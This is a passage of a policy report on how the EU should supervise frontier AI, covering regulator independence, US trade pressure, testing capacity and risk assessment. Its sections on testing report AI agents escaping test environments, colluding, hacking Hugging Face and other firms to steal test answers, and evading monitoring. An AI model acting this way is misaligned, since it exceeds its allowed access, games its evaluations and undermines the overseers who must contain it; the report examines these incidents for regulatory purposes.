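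The best-known conflict between promoting an industry and supervising it comes from nuclear power. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged civilian reactors and licensed them. Critics accused it of playing down safety problems to help the industry grow. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate energy agency.

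The Atomic Energy Commission was already an independent agency before this split, although people often cite the split as an argument for independence. The law protected the agency's members from dismissal without cause. Its problem was that its two jobs conflicted. The EU should therefore not put the units of the AI Office that promote AI under the same management as those that supervise it. The European Commission could separate them by reorganising its own departments, although both would still answer to the same group of commissioners.

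The split also took time to change how the regulators behaved. Many of the new body's staff came from the old one, and after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived. Later critics complained instead that a body responsible only for safety had too little reason to care about the cost of delay. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. An AI agency with no duty to promote the industry could face the same criticism.

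### Three delayed decisions

In 2025 and 2026 the Commission reportedly held back three sets of decisions against American companies because of trade talks.

| Case | When the Commission reportedly planned to act | When it acted | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, under the Digital Markets Act | Mid-April 2025 | 23 April 2025 | €500 million and €200 million |
| Google's advertising technology, under competition law | 1 September 2025 | 5 September 2025 | €2.95 billion |
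| Google Search and Google Play, under the Digital Markets Act | March 2026 | 23 July 2026 | €890 million |

In February 2025, the Commission insisted that it would not delay the Apple and Meta decisions, according to *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions* (Meyer, 2025). Two months later, Engadget's *EU regulators reportedly delayed Apple and Meta penalty announcements* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Commission had postponed the announcements shortly before the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, met American officials in Washington. A spokesperson replied that the technical work was complete but the Commission had never announced a date. The fines followed about a week later, while the EU and the United States were still discussing tariffs (Akkoc, 2025).

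The advertising case has the strongest evidence, because several news organisations had their own sources. *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) reported that the Commission withdrew the decision hours before the planned announcement, after opposition from Šefčovič and lobbying from Washington. *Google Adtech Fine on Hold as EU Awaits Lower US Car Duties* (Insurance Journal, 2025) cited three people who said the Commission was waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%.

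The Commission denied that Šefčovič had intervened and said its investigation was continuing (Agence Europe, *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*). Šefčovič came close to confirming it, saying that using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*). The delay lasted four days, but the head of Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, warned that competition policy must not become a pawn of the Trump administration, Gizmodo reported.

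The longest delay is also the most disputed. heise online's *Halt of Google fine?* describes reports by Capital Forum and the newspaper Handelsblatt that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stopped the fine herself after the investigation had finished. Zenner and Koomen present her intervention as fact. But the civil society groups that protested acknowledge in their letter, published by Check My Ads (2026), that "such a decision has not been confirmed".

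The delay may have other explanations. The Digital Markets Act sets a timeline of 12 months for such decisions, and this one took 28. Ribera called the cases complicated, and *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) says regulators reportedly wanted to give Google more time to propose changes. Zenner and Koomen themselves say that the Commission has 76% fewer staff than it needs to supervise companies under the Act. A shortage that large could cause missed deadlines even without any influence from Washington.

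The dates, the fines and the public American demands are well documented. The claim that trade officials objected to at least one fine rests on several consistent reports from unnamed sources. It is only an inference that the pressure changed the outcome of any case, since all three ended in fines. heise online reported a planned fine for Google in the billions, and the final figure was €890 million. But Google had begun to change its services by then, and the Commission credited it with "substantial progress towards compliance", which would be a legitimate reason for a smaller fine.

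All three cases concern platform or competition law, not AI models. The closest link to AI is from December 2025, when the US Trade Representative's office threatened retaliation and named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the French developer Mistral AI among them. A future case against an American developer might therefore bring retaliation against a European one.

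Delays like these would matter more for AI. A search engine that breaks the rules in March will probably still be running in July, so a late order can still fix the problem. A frontier model might have been replaced by then, and a late decision would concern a product few people still used.

### The enforcement game with numbers

Bruegel's enforcement game has these four outcomes under the same invented values as before (B = 3, L = 2, D(EU) = 5 and D(US) = 4). The EU's result comes first in each.

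| | US imposes a tariff | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | −2, −6 | 3, −2 |
| EU does not enforce | −5, −4 | 0, 0 |

Without threats, the EU enforces its rules and the United States gets a payoff of −2. If the United States makes a credible tariff threat, the Commission gives way and the US payoff rises to 0, without the cost of imposing the tariff.

Threatening is still risky, because the United States has to carry out the threat if the EU doesn't give way. Let q be the chance that the EU gives way. The United States' expected payoff is (1 − q) × (−6) if it commits to the threat and −2 if it makes none, so the threat is worth making only if q is more than two-thirds.

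An independent agency is meant to bring q close to zero, but q depends on whether American officials believe the agency is independent, whatever its founding law says. If they thought the Commission could still privately influence the agency's chair, they might keep making threats, and the agency would have to prove its independence by enforcing the rules despite a few of them.

A threat also works only if the other side believes that obeying will prevent it from being carried out. Let r be the chance that the tariff comes even when the EU gives way. Giving way then has an expected payoff of −5r, compared with −2 for enforcing. Once r is above 40%, even a purely political Commission should enforce, because giving way is too unlikely to prevent the tariff.

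This may help to explain why the Commission fined Google in July 2026. Washington was already preparing new tariffs to replace expiring ones, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). If the commissioners thought those tariffs would come regardless, they had little to gain by holding back the fine. Officials said the timing had nothing to do with tariffs, so this explanation is only a guess.

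### If the threat is real

If the United States never stops retaliating, the agency leaves the EU at −2 and the United States at −6. Both would have been better off if the EU had given way.

Bruegel admits that the Trump administration sometimes imposes tariffs that hurt its own country. In early 2025, its 25% tariff on the foreign content of vehicles from Canada and Mexico caused large losses in American manufacturing. A government willing to do that might also keep a pointless tariff against the EU.

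How much this matters depends on how likely retaliation is and how long it lasts. If p is the chance of a tariff, an agency that always enforces gives the EU an expected 3 − 5p, which is better than giving way as long as p is below 60%. Similarly, over ten years, always enforcing would be better if the United States dropped the tariff within six. But if a trade war cost the EU 12 instead of 5, the limits would fall to 25% and two and a half years. The case for committing the EU to enforcement is therefore much weaker when the EU would lose more from a trade war than the United States can tolerate losing itself.

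The months after the July fine give mixed evidence. Trump promised that the EU would "pay a very big price" and threatened a tariff, according to DW. He planned an investigation under Section 301, an American law against unfair trade practices, which was expected to take months, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. In November the US Trade Representative proposed new Section 301 tariffs, but based them on excess industrial capacity in 14 economies, not on digital rules (USTR, 2026). *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026), published by the Chinese news service Yicai, reported that the proposed rate for the EU was 15%, equal to the ceiling the two sides had agreed in July 2025.

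So the fine had not led to an obvious extra penalty by late November, but the pressure had continued. In October the Commission told national governments that Washington would not lower its steel tariffs unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). Bruegel's game does not include offers to remove an existing tariff. Independence is a disadvantage when such an offer is made, because the Commission could drop a case worth 3 in return for tariff relief worth 6, while an agency could not. The Commission might regret accepting, though, because each concession would encourage Washington to ask for another.

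An agency would also move some of the pressure onto lawmakers and the agency's own budget. In 2012 the Commission gave way to trade threats over a plan to charge foreign flights for their emissions, and no enforcement agency could have prevented that. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. He aimed that threat at lawmakers. Washington could also ask friendly governments to cut the budget of an agency that refused to drop a case.

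Individual officials could become targets too. In December 2025 the United States imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, citing free speech and the EU's treatment of American platforms. The head of an agency would not be responsible for trade deals but could still lose the right to travel to the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Requiring several board members to decide cases together would make it harder to single one out.

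### What studies of other regulators found

Bruegel describes the empirical evidence on independence as limited, and most of it comes from competition authorities and banks.

Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, most of them wealthy. Authorities with greater formal independence ranked significantly higher for the perceived quality of their work. Larger authorities also ranked higher, which suggests that money and staff matter.

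Perceived quality partly reflects reputation, so a prestigious authority may score well even if its decisions are ordinary. Countries that protect their regulators may also have better courts and better-trained officials. If those advantages explain why the authorities are good, copying their legal protections elsewhere would achieve less than the study suggests.

Ma (2010) found that actual independence improved the enforcement of competition and merger law. The benefit disappeared where governments granted independence only on paper and kept some political control. Guidi (2015) confirmed this in a study of EU competition policy. These results are compatible with Koop and Hanretty's if most governments in their sample respected the protections they had written into law.

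Koop and Jordana (2022) reviewed studies of financial and utility regulators, such as those for electricity and telecoms. Some studies found that independence significantly improved results, and others found no significant effect. The evidence that independence helps is modest, but there is little reason to fear that it makes regulators worse.

Other studies looked directly at political and commercial influence. Lambert (2019) found that American regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. If they acted against 100 in every 1,000 banks that did not lobby, they would act against about 55 in every 1,000 similar banks that did. Fidrmuc and colleagues (2018) found that competition authorities were less likely to challenge a merger if the buyer had lobbied beforehand.

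Bruegel uses these studies to show that political interference distorts enforcement, but Lambert's result complicates the case for an agency. American bank supervisors include the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which have far more formal independence than the EU's AI Office, yet lobbying seems to have worked. The same may be true of merger control, where Mehta and colleagues (2020) found more favourable reviews for companies in the districts of powerful members of Congress who sat on the committees overseeing competition policy. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American agencies that review mergers, had legal protection from the president at the time. Legislators who control an agency's budget and powers can influence it even if they can't dismiss anyone.

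None of these studies covered AI, and they apply to it only in part. Competition authorities deal with thousands of companies and can rely on decades of court rulings, so outsiders can often tell a weak decision from a strong one. An AI regulator would deal with perhaps a dozen developers and judge safeguards that experts don't yet know how to measure, so mistakes or favouritism would be harder to notice. The studies also mostly concern pressure from domestic politicians or industry, which may work differently from a foreign government's tariff threat.

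Ma's finding probably applies best to an AI agency, because it doesn't depend on the details of competition law. If the Commission kept control of the agency's budget, its appointments and the list of models it could supervise, the agency might enforce no better than the AI Office does now. Lawmakers who couldn't agree on a truly independent agency would then have paid for a move that didn't improve enforcement.

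### Who would correct an independent agency?

Politicians who can't influence an agency also can't easily correct it. Maskin and Tirole (2004) give a reason to accept this drawback. Officials who don't need votes can take decisions that help society as a whole but anger particular groups. This argument is convincing when people broadly agree on the goal, such as honest accounts or stable prices, but less so for AI, where people disagree about how much risk is worth taking for better medicine or cheaper software.

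Independent agencies can also draw public blame away from politicians. If an agency ordered a developer to withdraw a model that thousands of hospitals used, ministers could say that the decision wasn't theirs, and the agency could say that it was only applying the law. Patients who thought the decision was wrong would have no elected official to hold responsible.

Supporters reply that companies can challenge an agency in court, as they can the Commission, but judges mainly check whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. A better answer is to limit what the agency decides. If elected lawmakers set the standards and the agency only checks whether developers meet them, voters can still vote out those lawmakers. This works for AI only as far as lawmakers can write clear standards, and at present they often can't.

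Inaction is harder to correct, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission illustrates. Zenner and Koomen cite the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who says it dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. Schrems has fought the regulator for years, and it may have resolved some complaints informally. Even so, its independence protected it from politicians who might have made it work faster, as well as any who might have told it to stop.

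An AI agency should therefore have to give reasons when it declines to open a case, and people with a direct interest should be able to appeal the refusal. The agency would need some freedom to reject weak complaints, because a developer could otherwise overwhelm it with complaints about rivals. Publishing how many cases it opened and closed, and how long each took, would let Parliament ask about slow progress without telling the agency what to decide.

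Capture by industry is the other danger. The Commission is already exposed to this, and Zenner and Koomen report that the five largest American platforms have more than one meeting per day with the Commission. But the Commission also hears from farmers, unions, hospitals and many others. An AI agency's staff would spend most of their time with the same few developers, who would know far more about the models and could offer them better-paid jobs.

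An independent agency should be less vulnerable to pressure through foreign governments, but it might be more vulnerable to direct influence from companies. Meyer notes that in 2025 Meta warned it would take its grievances to President Trump. That tactic works only if the enforcer has something to trade, and an agency should have less. Direct influence, through friendly experts, selective information and future jobs, doesn't depend on trade talks, and Lambert's study suggests that it is a serious problem even for well-protected regulators.

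Rules on outside advisers and waiting periods, such as those proposed for a new agency, would help. The agency could also move its supervisors between companies every few years so nobody spent a whole career overseeing one developer, although it would lose some detailed knowledge each time. Publishing the main results of its evaluations would let academics, journalists and rival developers compare how it had treated similar models. If it fined one company for a weakness it had overlooked in another, somebody with a reason to complain would have the evidence.

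## Who can actually test frontier models

Independence helps only if a regulator can find out what a model does. In 2026 the AI Office had trouble getting access to Anthropic's frontier model Claude Mythos, and then had to question two developers whose models had broken out of in-house tests. A standalone agency would have faced many of the same obstacles.

### What a testing hub needs

Skilled staff matter most, because a simple request rarely reveals everything a model can do. Testers have to give the model tools, rephrase the task and let it try again. If they do this badly, they may report that it cannot break into a network when a more patient criminal could get it to do so. Testing teams also need specialists, such as a biologist who can tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

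Computing power matters because some dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a model switches off its monitoring software in one of every 1,000 tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999^n, so testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it. If each attempt occupies eight chips for two hours, this test alone takes 48,000 chip-hours.

Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, so testers don't need permission, but they do need enough hardware to run it. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

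Testers who hold a copy of a closed model's weights become a target for spies, so they need guarded premises, computers cut off from the internet and staff with security clearance. They can avoid some of these precautions by working on the developer's own machines, but then the developer may be able to watch them.

How much testers can learn also depends on their access. Testers who can only chat with the finished product see what a customer sees. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone who stole the model could do with it, and reading the model's written reasoning may show whether it has detected the test. When the Commission consulted on its rules for model access, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, asked it to write the different kinds of access into the regulation. The institute also welcomed the power to make developers switch off logging during tests.

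Finally, other people have to accept the results. If the hub reports that a model completed nine stages of a cyberattack and the developer says four, a judge will want to know whether both gave it the same tools and the same amount of time. Publishing the method would settle much of the dispute, but the hub would have to keep the test questions secret, or developers could train their models on them.

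### The AI Office's staff and budget

Before the enforcement powers began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 were in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The two figures may differ because they come from different dates.

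Forty people is not many for this work. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks: biological and similar attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Split evenly, ten people would cover each risk across every leading developer in the world. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not seem to match its tasks.

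On 31 July the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Forkast, a news site and a weaker source, mentions a call for about 40 contract staff that closed on 8 September. If these are the same posts, the new staff had not started work when the office's powers began.

Money is also short. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding at €46.5 million, while Britain's AISI had started with £100 million. The comparison is rough, since neither figure is clearly an annual budget. It probably understates the gap in testing money, because the AI Office also supports research, start-ups and national regulators. At least two AI Office staff had moved to AISI that year.

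The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. According to Lawfare, it argues that the office's planned staff and budget look too small for the enforcement work ahead. Growing from 40 to 160 in four years means adding 30 people a year. If 15% of the staff also left each year, the office would have to hire about 45 specialists a year, in competition with AISI and the developers.

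Outside testers can fill part of the gap. In July 2025 the Commission planned a €9 million project to help the office evaluate models and monitor compliance, according to WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel as evaluators. But Lawfare points out that the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller than the office's team, so contracting out the work may only shift the shortage to the contractors.

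### Who got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not generally release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access to the model to secure their software. Outsiders had to judge the claim from public evidence. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear gain in finding them. A regulator with access to the model could have directly tested how well it finds flaws.

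Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. However, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web.

Legal form does not explain which bodies got access to Mythos. ENISA has its own legal personality and the AI Office does not, but this difference is not good evidence for a standalone agency, because AISI tested the model before its launch and is part of a government department.

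Anthropic does not appear to have explained the difference publicly. One likely reason is that ENISA helps organisations defend themselves, which was the stated purpose of the limited release. Another is that neither ENISA nor AISI can fine Anthropic, whereas the AI Office was about to gain that power. If the second reason mattered, Anthropic would have treated a new agency with enforcement powers the same way as the AI Office.

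The office also could not require access at the time. Virkkunen noted that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the enforcement powers began in August. That should prevent the same problem with models on sale in the EU. The position is less clear when a developer lends a model to a few European organisations for security work, because lawyers could dispute whether the model is on the market. The Commission has promised a blueprint for "structured access" as part of its plan on AI and cybersecurity, and the blueprint could usefully cover such loans.

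### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web reported that the break-in was an attempt to steal the answers to the models' own test.

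METR, an independent evaluator, later reached a somewhat different conclusion. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be acting mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. A skilled outside team could therefore correct an early account within weeks, but METR has no legal right to a developer's records.

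Other developers had similar problems. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, partly by guessing login details that it treated as within the test's scope.

Similar incidents could also happen at a public testing hub, which would run the same kinds of cyber tests on the same models, probably with fewer engineers than OpenAI has. If the hub failed to contain a model, a European regulator might have to explain why its own test led to a break-in at a European company.

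Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that EU officials learned of the Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 developers received them, and those whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions.

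On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

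In November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions are sensible, but they are not a finding that either company broke the law.

Most of the answers will come from the companies themselves. The Scientific Panel had already told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. If a developer says its agents left their test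 environment three times, somebody checking whether the true number was 12 has to search the records of thousands of agents and recognise escapes that nobody labelled.

### Does the Act cover a model before release?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office had any authority over these incidents, since they happened during testing. The case against it comes from three definitions, which Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) sets out:

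- A general-purpose AI model does not include a model that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release.
- A provider is a company that places a model on the market.
- Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU.

On this reading, a company testing an unreleased model is not yet a provider, and the rules do not yet cover the model. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

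The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large training run until retirement. An unnamed Commission official took a narrower view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could act if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

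Under the first answer, the AI Office could check a developer's containment before anything went wrong, while under the second it would have to wait for an escape, by which time much of the damage might already have happened.

The text of the Act partly supports each side. The duty to notify the Commission about a model above the computation threshold can apply before training has finished, and therefore before release. The exemption for testing also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial that collects data about a system's intended use, so an accidental break-in hardly qualifies.

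If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the exemption would protect it much less for that model. OpenAI could reply that the version under test was different, since it reported in August that the models were running with reduced safeguards. For a model that European customers have never been able to use, the critics seem to have the better reading of the text. The Commission's position is stronger for a model that the developer later releases, because a duty to assess the model's risks could reasonably include what happened during its training.

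An earlier incident could force a decision on the dispute. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. OpenAI could answer that the Act required no report about a model still in testing, and a court would then have to decide which reading of the Act is correct.

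Even if the Commission wins, some of its strongest powers are poorly suited to these cases. It can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but that does little about a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem.

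Lawmakers could end most of the uncertainty by stating which duties begin with a large training run. Some American states have moved in this direction. Huxiu notes that Illinois' new law covers developing frontier models as well as deploying them, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment. In the EU, the Commission would have to propose the change, and Parliament and the Council would have to approve it.

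### What legal personality would change

| Obstacle | Would an agency's own legal personality remove it? |
|---|---|
| Pay is too low to attract specialists | Only if its founding law also freed it from EU pay scales |
| Staff need security clearance | Partly, because it could run its own secure site but member states would still vet the staff |
| Testing takes costly computing power | No, this depends on the budget |
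| Developers withhold models that are on sale | No, the Commission can already compel access |
| Developers fear that their secrets will leak to rivals | Partly, if it had no role in promoting European AI |
| The Act may not cover unreleased models | No, only a court ruling or an amendment can settle this |

EU agencies normally use the same pay scales as the Commission, so an agency would not automatically offer higher pay, the advantage people most often expect from one. The European Central Bank is an exception and sets its own. Lawmakers could give an AI agency similar freedom, but they could also create a special pay scale for testers inside the Commission. AISI is part of a ministry, yet its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it could work like a start-up within government because it escaped much of the usual bureaucracy.

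The case for an agency is stronger when it comes to protecting trade secrets. A developer that hands over its weights is sharing an asset worth billions of euros, and the AI Office belongs to a department that also helps European companies compete. An American developer might reasonably worry that other staff in the department could learn from its model. Strict internal barriers would reduce the risk, but a separate body whose only job was supervision would be easier to trust.

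An agency might be in a weaker position than the Commission to test unreleased models. Because *Meroni* limits an agency's discretion, a developer could more easily challenge an agency than the Commission for stretching its authority to cover such testing. The agency also could not propose an amendment to the Act and would have to persuade the Commission to do so.

### One hub or several

With a single European testing hub, a developer could arrange access once, and the EU would need only one secure site for model weights. Testers would also use common methods, so results for different models would be comparable.

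Splitting tests between hubs can make each hub less likely to catch rare behaviour. In the earlier example, a hub that ran 3,000 attempts had a 95% chance of catching the behaviour. If two hubs ran 1,500 attempts each, either one alone would have only a 78% chance. Pooling their results would restore the 95% chance, but the hubs would have to use the same test and trust each other's records.

If the test itself is faulty, more attempts do not help, but a second team can catch what the first missed. Suppose each of two teams has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If half of each team's misses come from a flaw in software they share, the chance that both miss it rises to about 11%. The institutes that use AISI's Inspect software can compare results more easily, but a flaw in it could affect all of them.

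Joint testing by national institutes offers some evidence for having more than one team test a model. In 2024 the British and American institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They attacked its built-in safeguards with different methods and both usually got past them, which is more convincing than either result alone. In 2025 a group of institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that the strength of the safeguards varied between languages. The reliability of the software that marked the answers also varied, which a team working only in English would have missed.

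These exercises were small and mostly tried out methods, so they do not establish how often a second team catches what the first one missed. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network of institutes that is developing shared approaches to evaluation, as Lawfare notes. Its members could help answer that question by testing the same model separately and comparing results only afterwards.

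The EU should have one well-funded hub do most of the testing and a second team repeat a sample of the most important tests using different tools. France's INESIA could be the second team for some models. AISI has more experience, but Stan reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted US reviews of new American models to come first. The EU should therefore not depend on AISI for a second opinion just before a release. The second team could often work at the hub's secure site, which would avoid making another copy of the weights.

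## Who should assess large-scale risks

A test can establish that a model is able to break into a company network. It cannot establish how many more break-ins Europe should expect, because that also depends on who gets the model and how fast defenders react. A very simple estimate would be:

break-ins per year = attacking groups × attacks per group × share of attacks that succeed

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make ten serious attacks a year and 5% succeed, causing 100 break-ins. Then a new model does work that used to need a specialist, so 1,000 groups can each make 20 attacks a year. At the same success rate, there would be 1,000 break-ins. If defenders used a similar model to repair their software and only 1% of attacks succeeded, there would be 200, even though the new model's test results would be the same.

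An assessor has to combine several kinds of evidence. Evaluations show what an attacker could do with the model, incident reports show what attackers have already done, and usage data show how many people have the model and what they do with it. Scenarios cover things that have not happened yet, such as thieves publishing the model's weights.

Much of this evidence is poor. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that sorts AI news into "incidents", which involve actual harm, and "hazards", which might lead to it. One entry, *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), covers warnings from EU officials in August. The monitor classed it as a hazard because the article mentioned no actual harm, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The label suits that article, but totals from such a monitor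 depend partly on how journalists report events.

Compulsory reports should be more reliable, but they may also have gaps. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Developers also hold most of the data on how their models are used. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) want the EU to monitor autonomous agents in cyberspace in real time, which would give an assessor some evidence that did not come from the companies.

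### What the EU has now

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their own models. Under the code of practice that most of them have signed, a company must assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) advises companies on how to do this. Dividing these responsibilities should make it harder for a manager who wants to launch a model to be the only judge of its safety. The companies have also discussed how to forecast when future models will reach higher levels of ability, according to the CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

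Developers can assess their own models honestly and still miss the combined risk. Suppose twelve developers each find that their model would increase successful cyberattacks by 2%. Each might reasonably call that acceptable, but together the models would increase attacks by about a quarter. No developer can calculate this total, because none sees the others' results.

The quality of these assessments may soon become a legal question. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that escaped from tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, despite the Act's exemption for research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

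The AI Office is responsible for monitoring unforeseen risks from general-purpose models. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs that models were evading human oversight. According to Uuk, the office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November to the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, academics and civil society. This review is probably the closest thing the EU has to a large-scale risk assessment. Parliament's 2023 text would have required such an assessment to be published every year, but the Act does not.

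Governments inside and outside the EU also support the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They review published evidence on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. They do not recommend policies, and they cannot demand a company's data or start an investigation. Because so many countries take part, no single government can easily suppress an unwelcome finding. However, the report is slow to cover new developments. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it held back because of its hacking ability, two months after the second edition came out. Shorter updates between editions help, but they still depend mainly on what others have published.

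### How a qualified alert works

The Scientific Panel, unlike the people who write the international report, can send a formal warning to a regulator. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue this "qualified alert" only when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. Companies, governments and members of the public cannot issue one, though they can try to persuade the panel to.

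*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the procedure. The figures in the table assume that all 60 seats on the panel are filled.

| Stage | What the rules say |
|---|---|
| Starting | Members can begin preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office |
| Getting a developer's data | At least 20 members must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it |
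| Voting | At least 31 members must support the alert |
| Deciding | The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to use its powers or close the alert |
| Following up | If the office acts, it first informs the AI Board, and three panel members advise on the measures |

An alert can lead to information requests, an evaluation, safeguards or a decision to designate the model as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), but none of these is required. The Act's preamble says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (the European Commission's *Recital 163*), but the binding article, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, says only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

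The two-week deadline is also weaker than it looks, because the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the office receives that information. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for data, but not when it closes an alert.

Panel members cannot work for AI developers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. They are less independent of the Commission, which selects them, decides whether to renew their two-year terms and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the panel's secretariat. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they would not be paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. This is a strange incentive,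 because the panel's most important job may be to raise problems the office has overlooked.

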